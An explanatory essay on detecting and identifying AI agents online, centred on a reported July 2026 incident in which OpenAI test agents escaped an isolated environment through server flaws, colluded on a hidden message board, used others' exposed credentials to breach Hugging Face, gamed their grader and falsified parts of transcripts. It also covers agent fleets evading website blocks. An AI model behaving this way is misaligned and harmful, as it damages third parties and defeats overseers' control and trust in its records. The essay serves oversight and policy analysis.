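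Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents completed their tasks anyway. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which it lists as a verified bot. It probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself. In this test, the free controls therefore mainly put an agent at a disadvantage for identifying itself, though Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

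### Detection as a backstop for a labelling rule

Signatures and detection each achieve little on a website that people use, but they work much better together. Suppose a detector flags 95% of agents, honest or hostile, and wrongly flags 1% of people. These rates are invented, and are worse than the laboratory results. The website from the earlier example runs the detector on its unsigned requests:

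| Flagged requests | No honest agents sign | 90% sign | All sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| From honest agents | 465,500 | 46,550 | 0 |
| From hostile agents | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Hostile share | 2% | 16% | 66% |

If no agents sign their requests, nearly everything the detector flags comes from an honest agent. With signatures but no detector, the hostile share of unsigned traffic is also low, at 2%. When signatures and the detector are used together, about two thirds of the flagged requests are hostile. This is a good reason to want honest agents to sign, even though hostile ones won't.

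But the detector flags 5,000 requests from people in every column. If hostile agents learned to imitate people so well that the detector caught only one in five of their requests, it would flag 2,000 hostile requests along with the same 5,000 from people. A website could reasonably use such a detector to decide when to ask for confirmation, but it shouldn't use one to turn visitors away.

Some people would also be mistaken for software far more often than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample. Someone with a password manager fills in a whole field at once, and someone who uses a screen reader may hardly touch the mouse. A detector trained on students could easily classify either of them as software.

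Privacy suffers as well, because the website has to record how everyone types and moves the mouse. Kang and colleagues cite an analysis of 150,000 users over two years, in which users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. An airline that collected such data to catch agents might be able to recognise Dana when she browses without an agent, even if she has deleted her cookies. Recognising her this way would also undo much of the benefit of an anonymous credential.

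Detection therefore works better for enforcing a labelling rule against providers than against individual visitors. If websites' records suggest that a product sends unlabelled traffic, a regulator can run that product on a test site and check whether its traffic is labelled. A single flagged visit is much weaker evidence, and even a correct flag identifies only the product, not its user.

### How investigators traced the agents at Hugging Face

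The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to one of the best-known AI companies, but for days neither that company nor Hugging Face realised this.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. They ran in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards turned off so OpenAI could measure their full abilities. They could install software packages through an internal server called Artifactory. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

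OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had met on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

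Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own anomaly detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company didn't know which model powered it. It had reported the incident to law enforcement. The two companies then connected their investigations, partly by chance:

- **July 17:** OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data.
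- **July 19:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Nobody yet knew that it had anything to do with Hugging Face.
- **July 20:** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. It also said that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account had turned up in its own investigation.

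Investigators therefore identified the agents from stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account, without using any agent identifier. They did so nine days after the break-in began.

### Would announcing have given an earlier warning?

A rule that agents must sign their requests would have done little to warn Hugging Face in July. The agents logged in with other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. They were already ignoring the limits of their task, so they would probably have ignored a signing rule too.

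A public register might have made tracing faster. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by July 16, and the register had linked that name to OpenAI's security team, the two companies could have spoken four days earlier. The register would only have needed to list providers and their servers, without identifiers for individual agents. But the breach was over by July 13, so this earlier contact would not have prevented it.

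The best opportunity for a signature to help came on May 26, when other OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face through an approved internet service inside OpenAI and used exposed user credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. If the approved service had signed every outgoing request, Hugging Face could have noticed more than six weeks before the break-in that software from OpenAI was using other people's accounts. But Hugging Face would have had to check for this, and most websites don't check signatures yet.

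Inside OpenAI, many research workloads shared a single Artifactory credential. A separate credential for each agent would have made the logs easier to read, but it might not have prevented the collusion. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, and two days later agents started another message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents could do this with only the permissions needed to install packages.

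A permission report would presumably have recorded that these agents could install packages and had no direct internet access. It would have accurately described what OpenAI had granted, but the agents could reach much more through flaws that nobody knew about. The report would have been useful mainly as a baseline for checking their behaviour.

OpenAI already had warnings of that kind. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call response team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline and repaired it, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Both times, staff knew whose agents were responsible, so better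 identification would have added little, and they needed a clearer rule about when to stop a test.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is a false alarm. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine that claim, because OpenAI's investigation and remedies were outside their scope. If the claim is right, monitoring by the provider would have given an earlier warning than any of the announcing schemes.

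The agents identified themselves to one another by names they had chosen. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task picked a similar name. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. An overseer should prefer names and records that the provider's infrastructure creates and that agents cannot alter.

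### Agents that outsiders found

Outside researchers have since found more unannounced agents, mostly from traces left on public websites. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more sites. Later that month, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, described agents that had used a public security-scanning service to get around limits on their internet access. The service's public records were enough to reveal the agents without help from their provider. The researchers dated the activity back to at least March 6 and linked some of it to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

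The same service led Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) to a different group, a large number of agents running on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud between September 28 and October 8 (*We found a Chinese fleet*). The agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. Their questions were mostly harmless, such as which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. But when Amap blocked them, they tried to get past its protections, and some used access keys that other people had exposed online. The researchers call them a fleet because they found no evidence that the agents were coordinating with one another.

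The evidence for the fleet's location was mainly technical. The agents' code ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) consistent with the infrastructure of Tencent's AI division, Hunyuan. The agents' calendars also suggested an East Asian time zone. This is good evidence of where the agents ran, but weaker evidence of who instructed them.

The researchers then added text to their website that agents could read but people couldn't see, offering help with finding data, and questioned the agents that wrote in. One described itself as an automated research agent checking a fact about a map for its operator. It later said it was running in a Tencent sandbox, but refused to give further technical details, citing security. An agent may therefore get around a website's defences and still answer honestly when asked what it is, so training agents to disclose this could help even when they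 carry no label. However, this agent's published answers didn't name its operator, and few websites will set up a conversation with every suspicious visitor.

Some of the agents also called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model, though Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. If Amap had relied on that name, it might have complained to Anthropic about agents running on Tencent's cloud. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model can be wrong about what it is. A signature from the provider's infrastructure wouldn't depend on the model identifying itself correctly.
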